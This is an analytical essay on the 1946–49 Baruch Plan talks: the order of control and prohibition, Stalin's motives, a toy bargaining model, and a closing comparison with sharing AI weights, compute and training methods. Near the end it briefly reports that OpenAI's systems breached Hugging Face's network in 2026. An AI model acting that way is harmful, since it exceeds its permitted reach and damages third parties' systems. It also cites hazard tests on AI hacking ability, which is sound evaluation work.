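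Bechhoefer thought that Baruch's stand on the veto let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because it shifted the quarrel from the substance of control to the general relations of the great powers. The quarrel over punishments also obscured how far the Soviet delegation would compromise on other decisions. One amendment it proposed in 1947 would have let the control body's own rules provide for majority votes on inspection "in appropriate cases". The other delegates could have asked which cases it meant. Wu, following Bechhoefer, blames Baruch for missing this opportunity, but Baruch had already resigned after the vote of December 1946, so his successors made the mistake.

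### Skobeltsyn's letter and the Stalin–Molotov cables

On 12 October 1946, the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, criticised its approach in a letter to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who supervised the Soviet bomb project and had a say in the delegation's instructions. According to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Skobeltsyn wanted the delegation to give up its "passive defense" and take a more active part. He considered its position weak because the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification and control.

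The leadership soon changed its language. On 28 October, Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". The next day Molotov gave a speech to the General Assembly, the main points of which he had cabled to Stalin two days earlier. He proposed a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on the military use of atomic energy as its most important task. He condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly and warned that one side's atomic bombs might meet with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else" from the other side. But the order of the steps had not changed, and the four points of his proposal did not mention international control.

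American delegates attacked that omission, and on 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add a fifth point. It would establish permanent international control within the "Security Council system", with special bodies to carry out inspections. Stalin agreed two days later. His only comment was that control of arms reductions should be separate from control of atomic energy, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent. Molotov proposed a small change to the wording in late November, and Stalin approved that too.

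In July Gromyko had dismissed inspection as overrated, but the Soviet Union now accepted inspectors in principle and accepted that they would stay. However, the phrase "Security Council system" meant that the veto could apply to control. The Soviet programme still gave priority to the ban and treated control as an addition.

The cables also show why Molotov wanted the fifth point. He told Stalin that the Americans were exploiting its absence, and Skobeltsyn had worried about the same weakness. In Holloway's account, neither argued that inspectors in the United States would make the Soviet Union safer. They were concerned with how the Soviet case looked, which is a reason not to read too much into the offer but does not prove that it was insincere.

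Soviet leaders handled the wider disarmament debate in a similar way. In early December, the Americans submitted a draft resolution on arms reductions to the General Assembly's First Committee. Molotov suggested accepting it as a basis, with stronger wording about the urgency of keeping atomic weapons out of national armaments. Stalin, who evidently took the voting figures seriously, told him to insist on certain phrases but not to propose additions, which he thought would fail. On 14 December, the committee unanimously adopted a text that included most of Molotov's wording. Two weeks later, on the day of the UN Commission's vote, Gromyko again asked for an early convention prohibiting atomic weapons, according to the Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

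Holloway warns that the attention Stalin and Molotov gave to these texts does not mean that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to keep the Americans from gaining politically by having it first. Pechatnov describes the same attitude at the London meeting in September 1945. Stalin thought that extra toughness was the best way to reduce the value of the American bomb, and he told Molotov not to fear a conference that ended without decisions. On this reading, the argument about the order of the steps was useful to Moscow even if no one there expected to win it. The argument could still be sound, and a leader who distrusted the Americans had good reason to believe it.

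### From one convention to two

The Soviet delegation returned to the subject in 1947 with twelve amendments to the first report. Several concerned the order of the steps. The delegates disagreed about whether to set up control and ban atomic weapons in one treaty or several and, if several, which should come first. The majority rejected the amendments.

On 11 June 1947, Gromyko gave the UN Commission a fuller set of proposals on control. Mines and plants would remain in national hands, but an international commission with its own inspectors would visit them periodically, check their accounts, and report to governments and the Security Council. It could also make special investigations if it suspected a violation of the ban. Governments would set out these controls in a second convention, which would rest on the one prohibiting atomic weapons. The Soviet Union thus kept the order it had proposed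 in June 1946, with prohibition before control.

The majority found the Soviet proposals inadequate. The Soviet Union would accept inspections at definite intervals but not resident inspectors, and American officials described its idea of control as mainly "bookkeeping and reports." The majority also complained that the proposals practically ignored secret plants. This was too harsh if it meant that they contained nothing on the subject, since they allowed special investigations. But a control commission that could investigate only after it suspected a secret plant would have struggled to find one without permanent staff or regular surveys. On 5 April 1948, the UN Commission resolved that the proposals ignored existing technical knowledge and did not provide an adequate basis for control.

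Soviet delegates changed their position on the order of the steps at the General Assembly in Paris in the autumn of 1948. They proposed that governments sign the two conventions and bring them into force at the same time. Under this proposal, the Americans would no longer have had to destroy their bombs before control existed.

| Position | End of atomic weapons | Start of control | Owner of the plants |
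|---|---|---|---|
| American plan, 1946 | At a late stage, when safeguards are effective | Before the ban, beginning with raw materials | The Authority |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | Within three months | After the ban | Nations |
| Soviet proposals, June 1947 | Under the first convention | Under a second convention, with periodic inspection | Nations |
| Soviet position from autumn 1948 | When both conventions take effect | When both conventions take effect | Nations |

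The ban still mattered to Moscow in the debate over quotas. The majority wanted the treaty to say how much dangerous production each country could have on its soil, so that the plants would be spread among countries as the Board had suggested. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, includes a draft directive of November 1948 instructing the Soviet delegation that quotas were no use without a prohibition of atomic weapons. The reasoning was probably the same as with raw materials. A quota would have fixed the Soviet Union's share of future production while leaving the United States with the bombs it had already made.

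By the summer of 1949, the six governments that had sponsored the UN Commission were trying to find out whether any basis for agreement remained. The United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949) contains the records of their meetings. The British delegate, Sir Alexander Cadogan, circulated a list of topics that put the system of control first and the prohibition of atomic weapons fourth. On 16 August, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, objected to this order, saying that control was only a consequence of prohibition and that without a ban there would be nothing to control.

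Cadogan replied that this might be good logic but did not fit experience. Governments with atomic weapons would want protection before giving them up, he said, and there would be no prohibition until a system of control had proved effective. John Hickerson, the American delegate, added that countries would want control even if no atomic weapons existed, in case somebody invented them. He insisted on a single agreement covering everything.

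Tsarapkin then said that his proposal concerned only the order of discussion, and that his government's position, that the two conventions should take effect simultaneously, was well known. The disagreement about timing was now narrower than in 1946. The Soviet Union wanted the ban and the controls to start on the same day, while Britain and the United States wanted the controls shown to work before the ban began. The disagreement over what the controls should be had not narrowed. Tsarapkin's convention would have created a system of periodic inspection, and the majority still wanted an Authority that owned the plants.

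Jean Chauvel of France did not mind which topic came first, as long as reordering the list did not also reorder the measures. The delegates agreed to begin with prohibition at their next meeting, on 19 August. On 29 August the Soviet Union tested its bomb, and the United States was no longer the only country with atomic weapons to give up.

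## Whether a different order could have been agreed

By the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union no longer asked the Americans to disarm before control began, but the UN Commission still had no agreement. A different order might have had better prospects in 1945 or 1946, before the two governments had settled their positions. That depends above all on what Stalin wanted. If he meant to build a bomb whatever he was offered, the order of the steps made no difference, but if he would have given up the bomb in return for real protection against American ones, the American schedule may have prevented an agreement.

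### Stalin and his own bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The most important was Stalin, who ordered the crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. According to their summary of the historical literature, he did not seem to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race, and expected to catch up with the Americans or offset their lead with larger conventional forces. He saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge and opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory.

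The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who used newly available Soviet sources, take a similar view. According to a 2009 *Times Higher Education* review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, Stalin would have refused to surrender the weapon to an international authority whatever tactics Washington chose. A 2005 Carnegie Endowment analysis attributes his refusal to the plan's limits on Soviet sovereignty and to the American lead it would have locked in, if only briefly. A different schedule could have shortened that lead, but it could not have removed the objection about sovereignty.

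Gromyko came to the same conclusion forty years after the talks. According to the Wilson Center, he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb project, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to part with the American bombs either. If Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs, an early American concession might have changed his mind, although historians usually cite Gromyko's remark as evidence that no plan could have worked. Gromyko was also speaking from memory about a leader who seldom explained himself to his diplomats.

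The Soviet crash programme proves that Stalin would not wait for the talks to end, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that no other order could have been agreed. A government may build a bomb because it expects talks to fail or because it wants something to trade. The United States also went on making bombs while it proposed to give them up, and this does not prove that its offer was empty.

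The closest thing to a test of a different order was a private conversation in the autumn of 1946, when the Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his government wanted no outside control. According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, Lindsay concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. This is evidence against the idea that an early halt would have led to an agreement. But Lindsay was relying on one conversation, and Sobolev was not responding to an American offer. Within weeks Molotov proposed permanent inspectors under the Security Council. The veto would have made them weak, but the proposal still went further than Sobolev's remark suggested.

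### The case for a lost bargain

Stimson worried in 1945 that the American monopoly would itself prevent an agreement. He had misgivings about the Soviets but, according to OSTI, believed that without an offer of full partnership they would begin "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". In a memorandum to Truman on 11 September he suggested a direct arrangement with the Soviet Union and Britain. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the other two governments agreed to do the same, and would impound its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one in war without the others' consent.

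Stimson's proposal followed a different order from both plans of June 1946. It would have stopped bomb-making at the start, whereas Baruch's plan left that until near the end. It would also have let the Americans keep their bombs under lock, which Gromyko's plan would not. It included no inspectors, so the Americans could not have known whether Kurchatov had really stopped work. Truman did not adopt it, so nobody knows how Stalin would have replied.

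Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, argues that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson had succeeded in 1946, and he blames the failure on the confrontational atmosphere that had replaced wartime collaboration. This supports acting sooner and in a friendlier spirit. It has less bearing on the order of the steps, because Acheson's committee also dealt with uranium before bombs and set no date for ending bomb-making.

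Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, attacked the order itself. He had raised the subject with Truman in July 1946. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Wallace wrote that Washington was asking Moscow to show both its cards at once and telling it that "after we have seen her cards we will decide whether we want to continue". Zaidi and Dafoe take the passage from Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*.

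Zaidi and Dafoe accept Wallace's criticism, but they do not think better drafting would have solved the problem. They argue that any staged plan gives one side an advantage at each stage, and that the two sides may disagree about its size. Drawing partly on Craig and Radchenko, they add that a transition safe for both countries was hard to design when only one had the bomb, and harder still as trust declined in late 1945 and 1946. Barton Bernstein's 1974 article "The Quest for Security" also divides the responsibility, since he found that neither government would take the risks the other required.

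Craig and Radchenko put the point most strongly. According to *Times Higher Education*, they argue that neither state could tolerate even a one per cent chance that the other would cheat. Taken literally, this rules out every schedule, because none could reduce the risk below one per cent. Both governments later signed arms-control treaties that they could not verify perfectly. This weakens the claim but does not refute it, because those treaties left each side with a large arsenal if the other cheated, whereas the 1946 plans would not have.

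*The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* does not excuse the Americans either. According to a second review, in *American Diplomacy* (2009), it argues that the Baruch Plan backfired and became one of the first acts of the Cold War.

### What Washington would have offered

A different order also required American officials willing to propose it, and Truman had publicly committed himself to the opposite before the Acheson committee existed. *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War, 1945-1946* (Resis, 1988) describes his speech in New York on 27 October 1945, in which he said that the United States would keep the bomb and its secrets until the world could safely outlaw it. *Pravda* printed the statement without comment. Ten days after the speech, Molotov told a Soviet audience that no country could keep a technical secret for long, and that the Soviet Union would have "atomic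 energy and many other things, too".

The politics became harder in 1946. In Craig and Radchenko's view, publicity about Soviet atomic spying made it "political suicide" for Truman to consider any scheme that meant trusting Moscow and giving up the American monopoly. According to *The Manhattan Project*, American officials also refused to give up the bomb, their counterweight to the Soviet army, without adequate controls. Groves went further and held that the United States could give it up only when the world had enforceably outlawed war.

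American support for international control was also shallow. Zaidi and Dafoe, citing Herken, write that Baruch and his team wanted only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and that they gave up on international control when Moscow rejected their terms. Bernstein found that many scientists who might have criticised the schedule spent far more energy in 1946 on winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than on analysing the plans for international control.

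For these reasons Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough. The changes they can imagine producing an agreement are much larger:

- a Soviet Union content with junior status, perhaps because Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945
- fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia
- equality in both conventional and atomic weapons, so that each side had similar things to give up
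- leaders who feared an arms race far more than Truman and Stalin did
- an American attack, or some other form of coercion, that stopped the Soviet programme

None of these is a new schedule, but equality in weapons affects the order of the steps, because two countries with similar arsenals can make matching concessions.

### A model of sequential concessions

A small illustrative model with invented numbers can isolate the part of the problem that came from the order alone. No historian proposed it.

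Suppose that both governments value a completed system of control at 10. At each stage, either can leave and keep whatever position it then has, and it expects nothing if the other side leaves first. A government therefore continues if

*p* × 10 ≥ *L*,

where *p* is the chance it gives the other side of finishing, and *L* is the value of leaving now. The United States starts with a leaving value of 6, because it has bombs and plants. The Soviet Union can stay out and build its own bomb, which is worth 5.

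In the first schedule, the Americans surrender their bombs last. The Soviet Union opens its territory early, and the Americans learn where its atomic sites are. Washington's payoff from leaving then rises from 6 to 8, so the Americans will continue only if they are at least 80 per cent confident that Moscow will finish. Soviet leaders doubt that Washington trusts them that much, and they put the chance that it will finish at 0.4. Joining is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to them, and staying out is worth 5, so they stay out, although both governments would have preferred the completed system.

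Now suppose that the two sides take turns, and the Americans answer each Soviet concession with one they cannot easily reverse. The value to the Americans of leaving falls from 6 to 2 as they give up their bombs and plants. By the later stages, Washington needs to be only 20 per cent confident in Moscow to continue. If Soviet leaders raise their estimate to 0.7, joining is worth 7 to them, so they join.

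| | Bombs surrendered last | Alternating concessions |
|---|---|---|
| American value of leaving, at the start | 6 | 6 |
| American value of leaving, at a late stage | 8 | 2 |
| Confidence in Moscow that Washington then needs | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Soviet estimate that Washington will finish | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Soviet value of joining | 4 | 7 |
| Soviet value of staying out | 5 | 5 |
| Soviet decision | Stays out | Joins |

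The estimates of 0.4 and 0.7 are assumptions, but there is a reason for the second to be higher. If the bombs go last, a government that plans to cheat gains by signing, because it can collect the maps and leave with 8 instead of the 6 it would have by never starting. Moscow could therefore learn nothing about American intentions from American agreement to that schedule. Under the alternating schedule, a government that planned to leave halfway would lose by starting, so signing would be some evidence of good faith.

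The rise from 6 to 8 also has some basis in the history. Zaidi and Dafoe report that American planners had immense difficulty choosing targets in the Soviet Union because they had so little intelligence. They count poor intelligence among the reasons the United States never launched a preventive strike, which several American generals favoured in these years. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic sites bombed. A survey that showed foreigners where those sites were would have removed one obstacle to such an attack.

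In the model, the historians' disagreement can also be expressed as one number, the value Stalin placed on a completed system of control. Moscow joins only if the estimate is at least 0.5, and the order of the steps can move the estimate across that line. But suppose that Stalin valued a completed system at 4, because it would have opened his country to foreigners for good and denied him a bomb. Even if he were certain of the Americans, joining would be worth less to him than the 5 he would get by staying out, so he would refuse to join under every schedule. Chace has to believe that the value was above 5, while Craig and Radchenko think, in effect, that it was below.

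Washington could also get 6 by leaving at the start under either schedule, so it would accept alternating concessions only if it put the chance of Soviet completion at 60 per cent or more. At 30 per cent, it would expect only 3 and would refuse. The alternating schedule reassures Moscow by removing the American insurance that had made stages acceptable to Bush and Groves. An administration that feared "political suicide" over any scheme of trust was unlikely to be 60 per cent confident in Stalin.

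### Alternating and simultaneous schedules

An alternating schedule for 1946 might have looked like the following illustrative one. Most of its parts come from proposals that American officials had made by March of that year.

| Step | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports its uranium and thorium to the Authority | Stops assembling bombs and stores new explosive material as bars |
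| 2 | Admits the Authority's geologists to part of its territory | Admits inspectors to Oak Ridge and Hanford to count the bars |
| 3 | Puts its mines under the Authority | Gives the Authority the bars and some of the bombs |
| 4 | Opens the rest of its territory and accepts the Authority's plants there | Gives the Authority its plants, its remaining bombs and the know-how to build more plants |

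The opening exchange is easy to defend. Bush and Groves had thought of the bars in 1945, and neither side would have lost much if the scheme had stopped there. Handing over bombs is harder to defend. The United States had fewer than ten at the end of 1946 and could not give up a share of them without revealing how few it had. It could also have replaced them as long as Hanford and Oak Ridge were running. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the stockpile grew from 13 at the end of 1947 to 50 in 1948, so surrendering a few bombs would have reduced, only for some months, the value to the United States of leaving the scheme.

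The Board of Consultants had recognised that the American government could seize back any plant on its own soil, so a lasting fall from 6 to 2 would have required the Authority to dismantle some American plants or build equivalent ones abroad. Building plants abroad would have taken years and required the know-how that Washington most wanted to hold back.

The Soviet side of the schedule has a similar flaw. Opening the country one region at a time limits both what Moscow loses and what the Americans gain at each step. A secret plant could have stood in the last region to open, so the Americans would have had little assurance until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the general problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed. Monitoring thorough enough to rule out a secret programme may also expose the monitored country to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard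 to imagine any scheme in 1946 that would have given the United States enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

A simultaneous schedule avoids the question of who goes first. Stimson's proposal was partly simultaneous, since all three governments would have stopped work together. Under the Soviet position of 1948, both conventions would have legally taken effect on the same day. But disarmament and inspection could not have proceeded at the same pace. Technicians can take apart a small stockpile in weeks, whereas the Board expected the survey of raw materials to continue indefinitely. If both had begun at the same time, the American bombs would have been gone long before the inspectors had learned much.

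To keep the exchange even, the Americans would have had to give up their bombs and plants in proportion to the progress of the survey. With an alternating schedule of many small steps, neither side could gain much by leaving after any one of them. The Cohen–Pasvolsky proposal had already moved a little way towards this by letting stages overlap. But somebody would have had to measure progress on each side and decide that they matched. More steps would have required more of these decisions, and each could have caused delay.

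### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is that disclosure could bring the Soviet bomb nearer. The Soviet value of leaving stays at 5 throughout the model, but in reality American know-how would have raised it. If Moscow joins the alternating schedule with its estimate of 0.7, receives enough engineering knowledge to speed up its own programme, and now values leaving at 8, it will leave, because continuing is worth 7. Washington can foresee this, so it will either withhold the know-how or not begin.

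Giving up bombs, plants or bars of fissile material would have reduced what the United States stood to gain by leaving the agreement. Sharing knowledge would have done little to reduce that gain and would have increased the Soviet Union's. A schedule that began with physical concessions and kept know-how for later would therefore have been safer for both sides. The American schedule instead began with scientific information, which delegates needed to judge the plan, and ended with the bombs.

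Time, like disclosure, made staying out more valuable to Moscow, because it brought the Soviet bomb closer. Kurchatov's team started its first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the UN Commission voted. An estimate high enough to persuade Moscow to join in 1945 might not have been high enough in 1948. This is the best argument for Stimson's haste, though an early approach would also have come when the Americans felt surest of their lead.

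The model also assumes that a government gets nothing if the other side leaves, but Moscow would still have had its scientists and its mines. If that position was worth 3, joining the American schedule would have been worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8, and Moscow should have joined. Any value above about 1.7 reverses the result, which therefore depends heavily on invented numbers. If Moscow could have recovered easily from a collapse, it is doubtful that the order of the steps explains its refusal. But Soviet leaders who feared an attack on newly discovered sites would have put that value near zero.

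Both countries also had interests outside atomic energy. According to Resis, Stalin told visiting American congressmen in September 1945 that a loan of six billion dollars would open a vast Soviet market to American goods. A loan paid out in stages could have given Moscow a financial reason to stay in the agreement without revealing anything about bombs. But Congress might not have approved the money, and disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran were dividing the two governments at the same time.

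Finally, the model treats each government as a single decision-maker. In Washington, Wallace and Groves would have valued leaving very differently. Support from Stimson and Byrnes varied with their assessment of Soviet flexibility and of American progress on the bomb. Soviet leaders could not tell which Americans would be in charge at the last stage.

### The documents that would settle the matter

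The evidence is thinnest for the period that matters most, between Baruch's appointment in March 1946 and Gromyko's speech on 19 June. The Stalin–Molotov cables that the Wilson Center published come mostly from the last three months of 1946, after Gromyko had announced the Soviet order of steps. The most useful papers from the earlier period would be the drafts of the Soviet convention, any comments by Stalin on the American Report, and the instructions to Gromyko from the Foreign Ministry and from the Special Committee, the body under Beria that ran the bomb project. If Stalin or Beria discussed the terms on which Kurchatov might slow down or stop, the case for a lost bargain would become much stronger. If the drafts dealt only with how to embarrass the Americans, Gromyko's later judgement would look right.

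Two smaller records would also be useful. If Sobolev wrote a report of his talk with Lindsay, it might show whether he spoke on instructions. The other would be a note of Stalin's reaction to a cable from the deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Dekanozov. On 20 November 1946 Dekanozov told him that the American ambassador, Smith, had described Truman as interested in the control of atomic energy, and that Smith hoped to see Stalin when he returned from Sochi. Stalin's reaction would show how he treated a private approach, away from the speeches in New York.

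The American papers are far more open. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* directs readers to the published documents on international control, national security policy and Soviet attitudes, and to the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. It would be useful to find a serious study in the American papers, by Baruch's staff or the Joint Chiefs of Staff, of what the United States could give up before the final stage and still feel safe. Such a study would show whether Washington had a second offer in reserve. Even a complete Soviet file might not show how Moscow would have responded to that offer, since the Americans never made it.

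## How AI secrets differ from atomic secrets

In 1946 the American government could risk sharing some science early because it would still have its bombs, plants and uranium if the plan collapsed. A multinational AI project, in which several states would develop the most capable AI together, raises the same problem of what to share and when. Each member would want to know its breakdown position, meaning what it would still hold if the project broke up halfway.

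Developers train an AI model by running an algorithm over huge quantities of data on specialised chips. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress in the most advanced AI depends on data, better algorithms and compute (the hardware and infrastructure that do the calculations).

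### The kinds of AI secret

| In an AI project | Nearest counterpart in 1946 | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Published science | Theory | Most of it is already public |
| Training methods and data | Know-how | Much of it is in files that one person can copy |
| Results of hazard tests | Proof that a bomb works | Outsiders can run similar tests on models they download |
| Model weights | The bomb and its design | Copying is almost free, and the owner keeps the original |
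| Computing hardware | Plants and fissionable material | Companies sell it, and a few chips are enough for much research |

Little of the basic science behind AI is secret. Researchers have published the general design of today's language models, so a government joining a project would learn little about it that its own scientists had not already read. The design has also changed slowly. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, and finds that their algorithms do not look very different.

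Developers are more secretive about how they train their best models, but rediscovering many of these methods would take little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that about half came from experiments with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A project that withheld such a method would gain little time, because a small foreign team could find it independently.

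Other methods are closer to the know-how of Oak Ridge and Hanford. Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers must pay for large experiments to learn which ideas to trust. Data preparation also takes a lot of work. Epoch AI's essay attributes much of the recent gain in efficiency to better training data, on which the leading companies spend billions of dollars. But much of what AI developers have learned is in source code, experiment logs and datasets, which an employee could copy in an afternoon. A partner would still need skilled people to use them, but sharing them would be much faster than training foreign engineers at Hanford.

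Hazard tests measure whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks. Like the bombing of Hiroshima, a published result reveals that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the organization's October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Attackers can learn from this that the approach works and how much to budget for it, though the attack code itself would be far more useful to them. Defenders learn the same thing, so delaying such results would also delay their preparations.

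### Weights, hardware and the breakdown position

Giving the Authority an atomic bomb would have left the United States with one fewer, and nobody could have made another without a supply of fissionable material. An AI model's weights are a file, so a partner that received them could make as many copies as it liked, and the project could never confirm that the partner had deleted them all.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the extreme case of disclosure. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or ban users, and users can remove its safeguards. A government that received weights privately would have the same freedom as these users, but fewer people would have it.

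A project could let its partners use a model without giving them the weights, but the model's outputs would still disclose something. Developers can train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Both models were small by current standards, so these figures may not hold for the best ones.

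Hardware would still protect a country that had lost exclusive control of its model weights. With ten times as many chips as a rival, it could run about ten times as many copies of the same model. It could also train a more capable successor, which a rival with only a few chips could not. And because the chips would be in data centres on its territory, it could cut off foreign partners, much as the Board thought the American government could take back Oak Ridge.

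The protection also extends to some training methods. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an experimental study, the value of better algorithms depends on the scale of training. Most of the gain it measured came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which current language models use. Epoch AI reports from the same experiments that the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A rival without large hardware would therefore gain less from learning such a method. But the researchers extrapolated their result to training runs about 100,000 times larger than their largest experiments.

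Hardware protects much less against a rival that wants to use a model only a few times. In one of AISI's tests, a model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. At list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before.

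The United States could share atomic theory in 1946 because a country also needed plants to build a bomb. A country that receives an AI model's weights needs only modest hardware to run the model. The countries that shared it could still do more work with AI and would be ahead in developing the next model, but they could not stop the recipient from using the shared one.

### The lag of open models

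Weights lose their value as a secret when someone else trains an equally good model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how long this takes, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the best open model and the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months when the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. An earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

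The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host open models, and poor hosting may lower the scores.

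The figures for hacking are similar. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. AISI warned that open developers might not match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April.

The Acheson committee thought its first disclosures might save a capable rival as much as a year out of five. In AI, closed models lead open ones by less than a year, so if a project waited a year to share a model's weights, its partners could probably have downloaded something comparable already. But estimates of this lead compare public releases, which open developers can study and imitate. A project that kept its models entirely in-house might stay ahead for longer, though nobody has measured by how much.

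### Algorithmic progress

Hardware also protects a lead less over time, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at a factor of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of six, within a range of one to fifty. Epoch AI's essay collects published estimates from 1.1 to 300, and its own guess is ten, with an 80 per cent interval from two to fifty.

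*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate than Epoch AI's guess of ten. It comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans. The post estimates catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached, which is the more relevant measure for a rival. It plots the models that needed the least compute to reach each capability level between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Its forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post found rates of 16 to 26 reasonable, or slightly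 high, for the falling cost of a given test score, but too high for catch-up progress.

A rough calculation shows what these rates would do to a lead in hardware. Suppose that a rival has one-tenth of the compute that the leader used to train its best model, and that the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor of *g* each year. The rival can match it after *t* years, where

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g*.

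| Source | Central estimate of *g* | Time to match the model | Time across the source's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 15 months | 7 months to never |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 12 months | 7 to 40 months |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 20 | 9 months | 5 to 40 months |

The calculation assumes that the rival's hardware does not grow and that it obtains each improvement as it appears. Keeping training methods secret could make the second assumption false and so lengthen these times, perhaps considerably. By the time the rival matched a model, the leader would also have used the same improvements to train a better one. This would preserve the leader's relative position, but it would not prevent the rival from acquiring a particular dangerous capability.

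Actual models have sometimes caught up faster. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used about eleven times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model released less than six months later, according to Epoch AI's data. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Capabilities Index and Kimi K2.5 scored 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 compute figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

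A rival needed a separation plant as much at the end of 1946 as at the beginning. A lead in chips, by contrast, lasts only if its owner keeps adding chips. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a country whose stock of chips stayed the same would soon be unable to train a leading model.

### The differences listed in 2021

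Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why early nuclear technology is a poor analogy for AI. One is that governments controlled and paid for atomic work, whereas private companies develop most AI and would probably continue whatever governments did. Companies also made nearly all the leading models in Epoch AI's 2026 comparison. Governments have become more involved, but they don't own the technology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly leaves out open ones. Truman could offer the Authority American secrets because his government owned them, but a president today would have to get an AI company's weights from the company before giving them to foreign governments.

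The difference in openness has narrowed most since 2021, when Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as more international, widely held and public than nuclear technology had been. That still holds for the basic science and for open models, but companies now reveal little about their most advanced work. Epoch AI often has to guess how much compute companies used. It could not work out a trend for post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to reason, because companies publish too little about it. AI secrets now resemble those of 1946 more than they did in 2021, though few would last as long.

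Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that the dangers of AI were harder to see than those of a bomb. Tests like AISI's have made the danger from hacking easier to measure, and there has been at least one serious incident. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's systems breached the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, and that Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself. Still, nothing has shown the public the dangers of AI as Hiroshima showed those of the bomb.

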